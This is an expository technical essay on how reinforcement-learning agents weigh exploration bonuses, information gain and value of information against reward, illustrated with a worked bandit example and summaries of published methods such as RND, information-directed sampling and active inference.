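An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck in front of anything unpredictable. In the standard thought experiment, the agent finds a television showing random static. It can never learn to predict the next image, so it keeps earning the bonus by watching. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a maze and found that it drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal reliably.

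The same problem arose in Montezuma's Revenge when Burda and colleagues made the game randomly repeat some of the agent's moves. The agent with the next-observation bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway. RND avoids this particular problem because its target is a fixed, deterministic function of the observation.

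Another remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions, so that the reward stops when there is nothing left to learn. Burda and colleagues considered such methods too computationally demanding to use at scale, and recent work has tried to make them practical. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) monitors the agent's learning progress, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards cumulative improvement in a model of the environment. *Curiosity-Critic* uses a grid world in which half of the cells show a new random image at every visit, so the agent must learn to avoid them.

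Another solution changes how the bonus adds up over time. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) built a small version of the television problem, in which an agent with a curiosity weight of 4 or more reliably learned to watch television instead of collecting the real reward. The paper then converted the bonus into the change in a potential, so that the agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls. These gains and losses largely cancel when the agent goes round in circles. With the converted bonus, the agent found the reward sooner than with no bonus and did not settle on the television. The bonus still had to be multiplied by 5 to make it comparable in size to the reward.

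### The weight is an exchange rate

The multiplier of 5 sets how much reward a unit of novelty is worth, and it can't be derived from the definition of a count or a prediction error. Suppose an agent in the running example adds a bonus of κ to Mild and to Feared until it has tried them. Mild then scores 8 + κ, so the agent tries it if κ is above 2. Feared scores −989 + κ, so the agent avoids it if κ is below 999. A κ of 100 therefore makes the agent try Mild and avoid Feared.

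Suppose someone records the same rewards in units a hundred times larger, so that Safe yields 0.1 and the bad result from Feared is −10. The problem hasn't changed, but the acceptable values of κ now run from 0.02 to 9.99. With κ still at 100, the agent takes Mild on the first step and Feared on the second. If the units were a hundred times smaller than the original ones, κ would have to be at least 200, so with κ at 100 the agent would never try Mild. Whenever the rewards are rescaled, the designer must rescale κ by the same factor.

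Bonuses also change size during training and between environments. Burda and colleagues therefore divided theirs by a running estimate of its standard deviation. This makes the bonus more consistent but does not determine how much reward one unit of bonus is worth. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first level has six locked doors but only four keys. To finish the level, an agent must save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the points for opening easier ones. Their agent rarely did so, because the novelty of saving the keys did not outweigh the lost points.

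A bonus weight that suits one task can be harmful in another. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested agents on a grid with an invisible path, where any step off the path sends the agent back to the start. They first penalized each step off the path by 1/128 of the success reward. This penalty didn't change the best strategy, but without an exploration bonus, all six network designs stopped exploring and never succeeded. With either of two bonuses, the two best designs succeeded 55% to 59% of the time.

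They then removed the fine and paid the agents for progress along the path. Adding one of the bonuses at the same weight made four of the five designs with memory worse, with one falling from 75% to 61%. The bonus had helped when there was a fine because the fine was too small to matter. But a novelty bonus doesn't distinguish a trivial penalty from a serious warning, so it would push an agent past either if the weight were high enough.

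### Learning reward and novelty separately

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, argue that designers should not combine the reward and the exploration bonus before the agent learns from them. Once the agent has learned a single value from the combination, nobody can tell how much of that value comes from reward and how much from bonuses for past novelty. Changing the bonus's weight affects only future rewards, so the agent has to relearn its values.

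In their method, the agent learns two separate action values. Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, and U(*s*, *a*) is the expected future exploration bonus. The agent combines them only when it chooses:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\,Q(s,a) + \kappa\,U(s,a)\,\right]$$

Both values include future steps, so the agent will walk through familiar places to reach an unfamiliar one. The designer can change κ at any time without retraining the agent, and setting it to zero makes the agent only exploit.

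Morere and Ramos compared this with the usual mixture on a grid with a cliff, using the same learning algorithm and bonuses. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling. When they switched exploration off after 30 episodes, the agent with separate values kept performing well, while the agent with mixed values got much worse. Multiplying all rewards by 100 and adjusting the weights to match made no difference to the agent with separate values but harmed the one with mixed values, because its single estimate had to start out optimistic about two quantities of very different sizes.

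On a simulated taxi task, exploration stopped as soon as an agent scored above 0.1 in five consecutive tests. Both types of agent reached this target in nine out of ten runs, but agents with separate values took 111 episodes on average, while the others took 242. After exploration stopped, agents with separate values averaged 0.08 and the others averaged −33.26. Agents using epsilon-greedy never reached the target.

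EMU-Q, developed for larger problems, gives a bonus for reaching states where the agent's action values are uncertain. It was tested on seven simulated control tasks in which the only positive reward came at the goal. Within 100 episodes, it found the goal in every run on five tasks, and in 90% and 60% of runs on the other two. A method with a bonus for information gain succeeded less often on all seven tasks, in 40% to 95% of runs, though on four of them it was faster when it succeeded.

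The separation makes κ easy to change but does not determine what its value should be. Morere and Ramos set κ by hand, both when they multiplied it by 100 in the rescaling experiment and when they chose its value for a simulated robot arm. When they lowered κ over time at different rates, a fast decline gave good results early, while a slower one did worse at first but eventually led to a better policy.

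### Setting the weight automatically

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, adjust the weight according to task performance. Their method, EIPO, trains one policy on task reward plus a novelty bonus and a second policy on task reward alone. It requires the first policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy that ignores novelty. Since that best policy is unknown, EIPO uses the second policy in its place. EIPO increases the weight on task reward when the first policy earns less task reward than the second, and decreases it when the first policy earns more.

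In tests on 61 Atari games, an agent with an RND bonus had a 49% chance of beating an agent with no bonus, so the bonus gave no overall advantage. EIPO with the same bonus had a 65% chance. On a smaller set of games, EIPO still did better than RND when RND used the best fixed weight found for each game, probably because the best weight changes during training. It usually shifts towards task reward, but in Carnival the agent needed more exploration near the end. EIPO was less consistent with another type of bonus, which may mean that its settings need adjusting for each type.

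The constraint applies to a policy's average task reward. It does not limit what the agent tries while learning, so EIPO would protect an agent from a lasting distraction but not from a single disastrous experiment.

*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) weights the exploration bonus differently in each state. A small network learns to raise the weight where novelty tends to precede task reward and lower it elsewhere. On four of five grid-world tasks, the agent learned faster or more reliably than with fixed weights. The method gave no clear advantage in a large empty room, where the agent almost never received any reward before reaching the goal, so there was nothing to correlate with novelty. A method that learns the weight from rewards has little data where exploration is hardest. Nguyen and Nguyen still set an overall multiplier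 of 0.001 by hand.

The number of possible combinations of weights grows exponentially with the number of bonuses. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) changes the weights during each episode instead of searching for one fixed set, and its method generally performed better with more bonuses. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find how the weights should change over training, which it describes as an unresolved question. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a bonus that persists changes the problem the agent is solving and can leave it with a worse final policy. The designer may be able to avoid this by letting the weight fall to zero.

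### How bonuses do on the five tests

The score is in units of reward only if the bonus is. The bonus in UCB1 and the standard deviation of an action's reward both scale with the rewards, so changing the units multiplies the whole score by the same factor. Bonuses based on counts or prediction errors are not in units of reward, so they need a coefficient to convert them.

All of these bonuses give credit for useless information. Suppose a fourth action yields either −1,000 or 0, with equal probability. It can't be better than Safe, so the agent has no reason to try it. Its expected reward is −500 and its standard deviation is 500. At κ = 2, a value that handles Mild and Feared correctly, it scores 500 and the agent takes it immediately, because uncertainty about how bad an action is raises its score as much as uncertainty about how good it is.

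The size of a possible loss can have little effect on how often the agent takes an action. If the possible loss from Feared were a million instead of a thousand, UCB1's range would grow with it, and the agent would still take Feared 11 times in the first 1,000 steps. With the belief-based bonus, the larger loss would greatly lower Feared's score at moderate values of κ. But the standard deviation also grows with the loss, so an agent with κ at 10 would take Feared however large the loss was.

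The scores also don't depend on how many steps remain. UCB1's bonus grows with the number of steps already taken, and on the last step of a run the agent may still choose an action only because it has rarely tried it. In the method of Morere and Ramos, a designer who knows when the run will end can fix this by setting κ to zero for the last step, but must still decide how κ should fall before then.

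The bonus can make irreversible losses more likely. An action value that counts all future rewards includes what the agent would lose in a trap, but a large enough bonus can outweigh that loss. Burda and colleagues let their agent count the novelty it expected to find after a game ended, reasoning that a curious player should not be put off a difficult jump when failing only means starting again. This helped the agent find more rooms, but it suits a simulator better than a world with real traps, where the agent may not get another chance to explore.

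They noticed a related habit in the trained agent. Once it had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that such situations are hard to reach and survive, so the agent has seen them less often than safe ones and still finds them novel. An agent that avoids danger has little experience of it, so a bonus for rare experiences draws it towards danger.

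## Trading bits of information against reward

Counts and prediction errors measure only indirectly how much an action would teach the agent. An agent with a belief can calculate this directly. *Information gain* is the amount by which the agent expects the entropy of its belief to fall when it sees the result of an action. If θ stands for everything the agent is unsure about and *y* for the result of action *a*, then

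$$IG(a) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[H(\theta \mid y)\right]$$

Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

In the running example, the agent learns nothing from trying Safe. Feared has two possible rewards, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so trying it can yield at most the entropy of the agent's belief about it, which is −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01, or 0.056 nats. Mild's reward can be any number, so an exact reading would have infinitely many digits and yield infinite information. If each reading instead contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the first try of Mild yields ½ ln(1 + 5²/1²), or 1.63 nats.

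### Why bits are not utility

Entropy depends only on probabilities. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* cites a 1966 observation by Ronald Howard, a pioneer of operations research, that two equally random processes can have very different economic consequences. For example, an action that pays 10 with probability 0.99 and 10.01 otherwise would yield 0.056 nats of information, exactly as much as Feared.

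To add information to reward, a designer has to choose how many units of reward, *k*, one nat is worth. The score is the expected reward plus *k* times the information gain. The table below includes an extra action, Digits, which gives no reward and shows the agent the next twenty binary digits of a long random number that has no effect on any reward.

| Action | Expected reward | Information gain in nats | Price above which it beats Safe |
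|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 0 | – |
| Mild | 8 | 1.63 | 1.2 |
| Feared | −989 | 0.056 | 17,800 |
| Digits | 0 | 13.9 | 0.72 |

Without Digits, any weight on information between 1.2 and 17,800 makes the agent try Mild and avoid Feared. The range is wide partly because the agent is so sure about Feared that it has little left to learn. But rescaling the rewards shifts the range, as it did for novelty bonuses. The range also depends on how precisely the agent can measure. With noise of 0.1 instead of 1, trying Mild yields 3.9 nats, although the extra precision would rarely change the agent's choice between Mild and Safe.

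When Digits is available, any weight on information large enough to make Mild worth trying gives Digits an even higher score. If the number has a million digits, the agent spends 50,000 steps reading it before it tries Mild.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give a more realistic example. A website can show a customer any selection from *n* products. The customer picks a favorite from the selection, and the website earns 1 if this is the customer's first choice overall, 1/2 if it is the second choice, 1/3 if it is the third, and so on. Showing everything is always best, so the website doesn't need to learn the customer's preferences. But a program that adds a bonus for information to its reward will hide the customer's first choice to discover the second, then hide both to discover the third. With a thousand products and a bonus of 0.2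 per nat, it shows more than 850 inferior selections before it stops.

Their remedy is to count only information about which action is best. Trying Digits then yields no information. Trying Mild yields 0.64 nats even if the agent sees its reward exactly, because only whether Mild is better than the alternatives matters.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy also avoid setting a price. In their method, information-directed sampling, the agent chooses its probabilities π for the next step so as to minimize the *information ratio*:

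$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

Here Δ is the regret the agent expects on this step, and *g* is the expected information gain about which action is best. Under this rule, an agent can choose an action with high expected regret only if it expects to learn a lot from it. Since the agent starts with limited uncertainty *H* about the best action, it can't keep accepting regret in exchange for information forever. If the ratio never exceeds Ψ, the expected regret over *T* steps is at most √(Ψ*HT*).

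Suppose first that Safe and Feared are the only actions. An agent that knew everything would take Feared in the 1% of cases where it pays 100 and Safe in the rest, and would earn 10.9 per step on average. The expected regret is therefore 0.9 for Safe and 999.9 for Feared. If the agent takes Feared with probability *q*, the ratio is

$$\Psi(q) = \frac{(0.9 + 999q)^2}{0.056\,q}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2 × 999*q* = 0.9 + 999*q*, so *q* = 0.9/999, or about 0.0009. The agent learns nothing from Safe, so its belief and this probability stay the same until it tries Feared. The chance that it does so within 1,000 steps is 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1000, or about 59%.

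The 0.056 has dropped out, so the probability is the same whether the agent measures information in bits or nats. It equals the regret from Safe divided by the extra regret from choosing Feared instead, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change it either.

When Mild is available, the expected regret from Safe is 2.04 per step, because Mild might be better. Mild's expected reward is only 2 lower than Safe's, which is less than 2.04, so the agent is certain to take Mild on the first step. After that, it again chooses between Feared and the better of Safe and Mild.

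Under this rule, the agent also tries an action less often when the possible loss is larger. If the possible loss from Feared were a million, the agent would take Feared about once in 1.1 million steps. The expected loss from these tries stays at 0.9 per step, whereas with Thompson sampling it grows with the size of the possible loss.

But the rule doesn't take the horizon into account. In the reversible version, a 1% chance of gaining 90 on every later step makes up for the expected loss from trying Feared only if more than 1,110 steps remain. The agent waits 1,110 steps on average before trying it, which is a reasonable compromise if it doesn't know how long the run will last. But it is just as likely to take Feared on the last step as on the first, and over 1,000 steps its expected regret is about 1,190, compared with 900 for always taking Safe. In the irreversible version, *q* is still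 0.0009, because Δ includes only the immediate reward, and half of all runs are over by step 770.

Russo and Van Roy explain why the agent has to choose at random. If its current belief alone determines its action, and that action reveals nothing, the belief doesn't change and the agent repeats the action forever. Choosing at random can give the agent a small, permanent chance of trying Feared, rather than making it try Feared at once or never.

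The method performs well when no action is dangerous. It immediately takes the revealing action, which Thompson sampling never tries and whose reward identifies the best of the others. In simulations with ten actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and 1,000 steps, its average regret was 18.0, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling and 130.7 for UCB1. Once the agent has computed Δ and *g* for each action, finding the lowest ratio takes fairly little computation. Some mixture of at most two actions always achieves it, so the program only has to check each pair. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) still uses this procedure. Computing *g* can be much harder, and Russo and Van Roy often approximate it.

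We can infer little about Feared from their general guarantee. It assumes that rewards span a range of 1, and when scaled to a range of 1,100, it still allows expected regret of up to about 8,200 over 1,000 steps.

### The square is also a choice

Dividing the square of regret by information seems to remove the exchange rate, but nothing in the problem requires a square. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, replace it with an adjustable exponent and minimize

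$$\frac{\Delta^{1/\alpha}}{I^{\,1/\alpha - 1}}, \qquad I = (1-\gamma)H + \gamma g$$

At α = 1/2 this is the usual square. At α = 1 the agent only exploits, and smaller values of α make it explore more. The information measure also includes the discount factor γ, so an agent that cares only about the next reward gives information no weight.

They tested this on a choice between two coins, which is simple enough for a computer to find the best strategy. One coin was fair, and the other was biased in an unknown direction. With the usual square, the agent gave up on the unknown coin too soon, and α = 0 came closer to the best strategy. With other pairs of coins, α = 0 sometimes explored too much, especially over long horizons. How the best α depends on the problem is still unknown.

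The exponent affects how long the horizon must be before the agent will try Feared. With α = 0, an agent choosing between Safe and Feared takes Feared only if its effective horizon is longer than about 1,110 steps, which is exactly when trying it is worthwhile in the reversible version. With the usual square, the horizon must be about twice as long. With a horizon of a hundred steps, the agent avoids Feared in both cases, which the original method doesn't guarantee.

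### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory of behavior with roots in neuroscience, takes the opposite approach and expresses reward in nats. It comes from the free energy principle, which describes agents as minimizing a measure of the mismatch between their environment and their model of it. The agent has a *preference distribution* P̃, which gives high probability to the observations *o* that it wants. It chooses the action with the lowest *expected free energy*:

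$$G(a) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \tilde{P}(o)\right] - IG(a)$$

The first term is low when the agent expects outcomes it prefers, and the second is low when it expects to learn a lot. Both are in nats, so they seem to need no conversion.

The conversion takes place when someone turns rewards into preferences. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, makes the preference for an outcome proportional to e^(λR), where R is its reward and λ is a positive number. Minimizing expected free energy then means maximizing

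$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,IG(a)$$

so the price of a nat is 1/λ. Suppose one designer makes a reward of 10 three times as probable as a reward of 8 in the preference distribution, and another makes it ten times as probable. Both want the agent to prefer 10 to 8. But the first has set a price of 1.8 per nat, and the agent tries Mild, while the second has set a price of 0.87, and it never does. The dividing line is a ratio of about 5.1, and it depends on how precisely the agent can measure Mild, which has nothing to do with how much anyone prefers 10 to 8. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that minimizing expected free energy maximizes reward in the limit where λ grows without bound, which is where the price of information falls to zero.

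Supporters of active inference derive the sum from the free energy principle, so they regard it as more than a convenient formula. Wei describes several problems with this derivation. The original argument was only an intuition that an agent that minimizes free energy should choose actions that minimize the free energy it expects. A later derivation assumes that the agent's future actions and observations have equal entropy, and nobody has established whether real environments satisfy this assumption.

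Wei offers a different justification. The standard version evaluates a sequence of actions as if the agent couldn't change its plan after seeing the results, so it misses much of the benefit of learning. The information term partly makes up for this. Wei proves a tighter limit on how far such an agent falls short of the *Bayes-optimal* one, which maximizes expected total reward under its own prior, taking future learning into account. But the proof assumes that the rewards are large enough to outweigh the attraction of information, and that every action the agent takes yields at least 2 nats. In the running example, even Mild yields less.

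A newer version, sophisticated active inference, does plan for how the agent's beliefs will change. Its expected rewards already include the benefit of learning, so adding information gain counts that benefit twice. Wei warns that this can distract the agent from its task if λ is too low.

Even a well-chosen fixed weight on information may fail over a long run. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, point out that the core theory doesn't specify the weight, and prove that an agent with a fixed one can permanently stop taking the best action. This can happen because information gain shrinks faster than the error in the agent's estimates. The gain falls roughly as 1/*n*, from 0.34 nats for the second noisy reading of Mild to about 0.005 for the hundredth. The likely error falls only as 1/√*n* and is still about 0.1 after a hundred readings. An agent that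 has had bad luck with a good action can therefore stop trying it before it has enough evidence to reject it.

They fix this by multiplying the square root of the information gain by the range of possible values and a logarithmic factor. This reduces regret to the order of √*T*, but if the agent's goal stays the same, the guarantee is no better than one based on counting visits. It also makes the weight given to information depend on the worst possible loss, as in UCB1.

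Two other recent papers address how to set the weight on information. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) guarantees that an agent will learn the truth and limit its regret if the weight is large enough, but leaves open how to find a weight no larger than necessary. A large weight would make Feared attractive. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) estimates the weight as the agent acts, and raises it when information is scarce compared with the regret of getting it. Once the agent knows Mild's reward, the only information left in the example is the 0.056 nats from Feared, at an expected loss of 999. A rule that made the two comparable would push the weight towards 17,800. The method also reduces curiosity as the agent becomes certain enough, so an agent that is already 99% sure about Feared might stop before trying it.

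### Exploration potential

In *Exploration Potential*, Leike (2016) measures uncertainty directly in units of reward. Leike objects that information gain can send an agent back to an obviously bad action. If three actions have average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and −1, and the rewards are equally noisy, each trial is equally informative, so an agent that seeks information will keep returning to the third.

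To calculate exploration potential, the agent considers each environment ν that it thinks possible and finds the best policy for it, π\*. It then compares the true value of that policy in ν with its own current estimate of the policy's value, and averages the differences according to its belief *w*:

$$EP = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\left|V_\nu^{\pi^*_\nu} - \hat{V}^{\pi^*_\nu}\right|$$

Errors about actions that could never be best don't count, so Digits contributes nothing. Leike proved that, under certain conditions, an agent learns to act optimally in the long run in every environment it considers possible if and only if its exploration potential falls to zero.

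In the running example, there is a 1% chance that Feared is best. In that case it yields 100, while the agent's estimate is −989, so this possibility adds 0.01 × 1,089, or 10.9, to the total. The possibility that Mild is best adds another 1.8. Leike tested a rule, MinEP, that always takes the action expected to reduce this total most. In this example, MinEP would take Feared first.

If the possible loss from Feared were a million, its contribution would rise to about 9,900. A larger possible loss lowers the agent's estimate of Feared, which makes the good outcome more surprising, so the measure gives the agent more reason to explore Feared the more dangerous it is. The measure uses the right unit, but for this purpose it should compare the good outcome with Safe rather than with the agent's estimate of Feared. The agent would otherwise take Safe, so it would gain only 90 per step if Feared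 turned out well.

Leike proposed exploration potential mainly as a measure of how much an agent still has to explore. In a test with four actions that gave rewards of 0 or 1, MinEP had less regret than UCB1 after 10,000 steps but did not beat Thompson sampling. Leike says MinEP is generally a poor way to collect reward in more complex environments.

### The case for separate objectives

In *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (2019), Erik Peterson and Timothy Verstynen argue that information and reward shouldn't share a scale because they have opposite properties. A student who shares an idea still has all of it, unlike a rat that shares a potato chip. Learning the same fact twice has no value, whereas a second chip is worth as much as the first.

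Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, therefore give the agent two independent policies, one that seeks only reward and one that seeks only information. They define the value of an observation by how much it changes the agent's memory, whether or not the change is useful or even true. They assume that reward and information are equally important for survival, and that curiosity is enough to motivate all exploration. At each step, the two policies compete for control:

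$$\text{follow the reward policy if } R_{t-1} \ge E_{t-1} - \eta, \text{ otherwise follow the information policy}$$

R and E are the latest reward and information value, and η is a boredom threshold that stops the agent from pursuing trivial information. Neither policy makes random moves.

The researchers compared this rule with seven others on bandit tasks with between 4 and 121 actions. It usually matched the best of them or did slightly better. In one task, where the best action looked worse during the first twenty steps, the other methods did little better than chance. The rule also held up much better when the researchers chose its settings at random. In a simulated search for food, it reached the maximum score sooner than an agent that learned from a mixture of reward and information.

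This is good evidence that curiosity can find reward efficiently when mistakes have minor consequences. But the rewards in the bandit tasks all lay between 0 and 1, so no action could do serious harm. The proof in the 2019 paper also assumes that rewards are either 0 or 1 and are never certain, because the agent would always choose a certain reward over information.

In the running example, Safe gives such a reward. Safe gives 10, and trying Mild yields only 1.63 nats, so once the reward policy has chosen Safe, it stays in control and the agent never tries Mild. Recording the rewards in units a thousand times larger reduces Safe's reward to 0.01, and the information policy can then take over. That policy ignores reward, and Peterson and Verstynen prove that it visits every state at least once, so it would try Feared however large the loss, and in the irreversible version it would enter the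 trap. Comparing R with E requires a common scale, and treating them as equally important sets the exchange rate at one unit of reward per nat, whatever the unit is.

Peterson and Verstynen admit that they replaced a problem nobody can solve with a related, solvable one. They also can't yet say how to choose the boredom threshold, which they call the next problem to work on.

Their idea of learning for its own sake makes more sense when the agent's goals may change. Kandemir and Çelikok proved that an agent whose exploration depends on its current goal can do very badly if an adversary picks each new goal after seeing what the agent has learned. Their repaired version of information gain doesn't have this weakness, because it measures the same thing for every goal. But that agent still adds the information term to its expected reward. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying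 Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* also treats the two as separate dimensions of an action, but measures both in reward.

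## Pricing information in units of reward

In 1966, Howard objected to measuring information by its entropy and proposed the *value of information* instead. This is the extra reward an agent expects from making better choices later because of what an action would reveal, so information has value only if it could change what the agent does.

Howard's example was a construction company that bids for a contract and could pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid. Suppose the work would cost the company 100, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 120 or 160. Without the spy, the company does best to bid just under 160. It then wins half the time and earns about 30 on average, whereas a bid just under 120 would always win but earn only 20. If the spy reveals the rival bid, the company can bid just below it and earn 20 or 60, which averages 40, so the information is worth 10. If the spy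 could reveal only the color of the rival's letterhead, the information would be worth nothing, because the company would bid the same either way.

In general, if the agent can see a result *y* before it chooses, and *r*ₐ is the reward from action *a*, the value of seeing *y* is

$$VOI = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r_a \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[r_a]$$

The first term is the reward the agent expects if it chooses after seeing *y*, and the second is the reward it expects if it chooses now. The difference can't be negative, because the agent can ignore *y*. Both terms are in units of reward, so nobody has to set a factor for converting information into reward.

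### Deriving a rule for choosing actions

Dearden and colleagues built their 1998 alternative to Thompson sampling on this idea. The agent holds a belief about the true value *q*ₐ of each action. Call the action with the highest expected value *a*₁ and the runner-up *a*₂. Now suppose the agent could learn for free that the true value of some action *a* is exactly *x*. It would change its choice in only two cases:

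1. Action *a* is not the favorite, but *x* is higher than the favorite's expected value. The agent switches to *a* and gains *x* − E[*q*ₐ₁].
2. Action *a* is the favorite, but *x* is lower than the runner-up's expected value. The agent switches to the runner-up and gains E[*q*ₐ₂] − *x*.

In all other cases the gain is zero. The agent doesn't know *x* in advance, so it averages the gain over its belief. The result is the expected value of perfect information, or VPI:

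$$VPI(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \text{Gain}_a(x)\,\Pr(q_a = x)\,dx$$

In reality the agent can learn about *a* only by taking it, which means giving up the favorite for one step. The expected cost is E[*q*ₐ₁] − E[*q*ₐ], so the net benefit of trying *a* is

$$VPI(a) - \left(E[q_{a_1}] - E[q_a]\right)$$

The term E[*q*ₐ₁] is the same for every action and doesn't affect which one comes out highest. The agent can therefore drop it and take the action with the highest

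$$E[q_a] + VPI(a)$$

This has the same form as an exploration bonus, but the bonus follows from the agent's belief and its alternatives, so there is no weight to tune. Once the agent is confident about every action, all the bonuses are close to zero and it exploits.

The derivation overstates the value of exploration in one respect, as Dearden and colleagues note in a footnote. A single try rarely reveals an action's value exactly, so VPI is an upper limit on the value of what the agent learns from it. In the running example, each action always gives the same reward, so the limit is exact. If each reward from Mild instead included random noise with a standard deviation of 20, one try would improve later choices by only 0.025 per step, but VPI would still be 1.15. Dearden and colleagues suggest multiplying VPI by a constant to correct for this, but leave the constant for future work. The constant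 would reintroduce a weight, although one that doesn't depend on the units of reward.

### When Mild and Feared are worth trying

In the derivation, *q* is a total over all future steps. When the agent faces the same choice at every step, it is easier to count rewards per step, because the agent pays for a try once and collects the gain on every later step. With *n* later steps, the score of an untried action is

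$$\text{score}_n(a) = E[r_a] + n\,G(a)$$

where *G*(*a*) is the VPI computed from rewards per step. The calculations below use the reversible version of the example and treat Safe as the only alternative.

Mild has a 34% chance of yielding more reward than Safe, and when it does, it yields 3.3 more on average. Its gain per later step is therefore about 1.15. Feared has a 1% chance of yielding 90 more than Safe, so its gain is 0.9.

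| Action | Expected reward | Cost of one try | Gain per later step | Later steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 8 | 2 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Feared | −989 | 999 | 0.90 | more than 1,110 |

On the last step of a run, each score equals the expected reward, and the agent takes Safe. With one step remaining after the current one, Mild scores 9.15, which is below Safe's 10. With two remaining, Mild scores 10.3, and the agent tries it. On the first of a hundred steps, Mild scores 122 and Feared scores −900.

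So in a run of a hundred steps, the agent tries Mild once and then sticks with the better of Mild and Safe. If Mild yields 8, the agent earns 998 in total, compared with about 360 for Thompson sampling and 1,000 for always taking Safe. It never takes Feared. If Feared isn't worth trying at the start, it won't become worth trying later, with fewer steps left, unless the agent's belief changes.

The two gains are close, so almost all of the difference between Mild and Feared comes from the expected loss from trying each action. If the possible loss from Feared were a million, the gain would still be 0.9, because the agent would drop the action after one bad result, however bad. But the expected loss from trying it would rise to about 990,000, and the agent would need about 1.1 million later steps to make up for it.

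Confidence affects the gain instead. If the agent believed Feared had a one in 10,000 chance of yielding a reward of 100, the gain would fall to 0.009 per step, and the agent would need more than 112,000 later steps to justify trying it. The gain depends only on the part of the belief that lies above the best alternative. If the agent believed that Feared's reward was normally distributed, with the same mean and standard deviation as in the original belief, a reward above 10 would be more than nine standard deviations above the mean, and the gain would be less than a billionth of a billionth per step. A bonus based on the standard deviation would be the same for this belief as for the original one.

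The agent also doesn't try the action that gives a reward of either −1,000 or 0, or the one that only reveals digits of a random number, since neither offers any gain. Rescaling the rewards multiplies losses and gains by the same factor, so it changes none of these thresholds.

However, the score does not forbid actions the agent believes disastrous. If enough steps remain, the expected gains from trying one can outweigh the expected loss. Trying Feared lowers expected reward on that step by 999, but with 10,000 later steps it adds 9,000 in expected gains, so the agent tries it despite being 99% sure of losing 1,000. Whether this is reasonable depends on whether one accepts expected reward as the measure, and on the agent surviving the loss, which the irreversible version rules out. The expected loss and gains also depend on the alternatives. If the agent has already found that Mild gives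 a reward of 15, trying Feared lowers expected reward on that step by 1,004 and adds 0.85 per later step, so the agent needs more than 1,181 later steps to justify the try.

### Why the calculation needs a worst case

An agent can value trying an action in units of reward only if it can put some limit on the expected loss. In *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds*, Dimitrakakis (2006) explicitly assumes that no action has an expected reward below some known number *b*. Without such a lower bound, no exploratory action would be worth the risk.

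Dimitrakakis then asks when an agent should try an action *i* that looks worse than its favorite *j*. Measure all rewards from the floor, so that the worst is zero, and let *q* be the favorite's expected reward. Let *p* be the probability that *i* is better than the favorite by at least some margin δ. The agent tries *i* for one step, keeps it if it is better by that margin, and otherwise goes back to *j*. With *N* later steps, the try is worthwhile if

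$$N\,\delta\,p > q - (q+\delta)\,p$$

The left side is the expected gain over the later steps. The right side is the expected loss from the trial step, assuming pessimistically that *i* gives the worst possible reward whenever it isn't better by the margin.

For Feared, the floor is −1,000. Measured from there, Safe is worth 1,010, the margin is 90 and *p* is 0.01. The condition becomes 0.9*N* > 999, so the agent again needs more than 1,110 later steps. The two results agree exactly because Feared has only two possible rewards and the bad one is the floor.

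Mild fares much worse because an agent that applies the same floor of −1,000 to every action treats each disappointing result from Mild as a loss of 1,000. Even with the most favorable margin, it needs about 1,780 later steps, so it would try Feared before Mild. If Mild had its own floor of −7, three standard deviations below its mean, about 29 steps would be enough. With the full belief, two are enough. A floor makes the calculation possible, but using a single floor for all actions discards most of what the agent knows about which actions are dangerous.

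Dimitrakakis also turned the bound into a practical algorithm, which sets δ by drawing a possible reward from the agent's belief. In bandit tasks with 16 and 128 actions, a higher discount factor raised the algorithm's long-run rewards but lowered its early ones. With 256 actions, it clearly beat Thompson sampling. Of the methods in that comparison, which included VPI, only E³ did better in the long run. E³ treats unfamiliar parts of the environment as highly rewarding. All rewards in these tasks were 0 or 1, so optimism could do little harm.

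### Experiments with VPI

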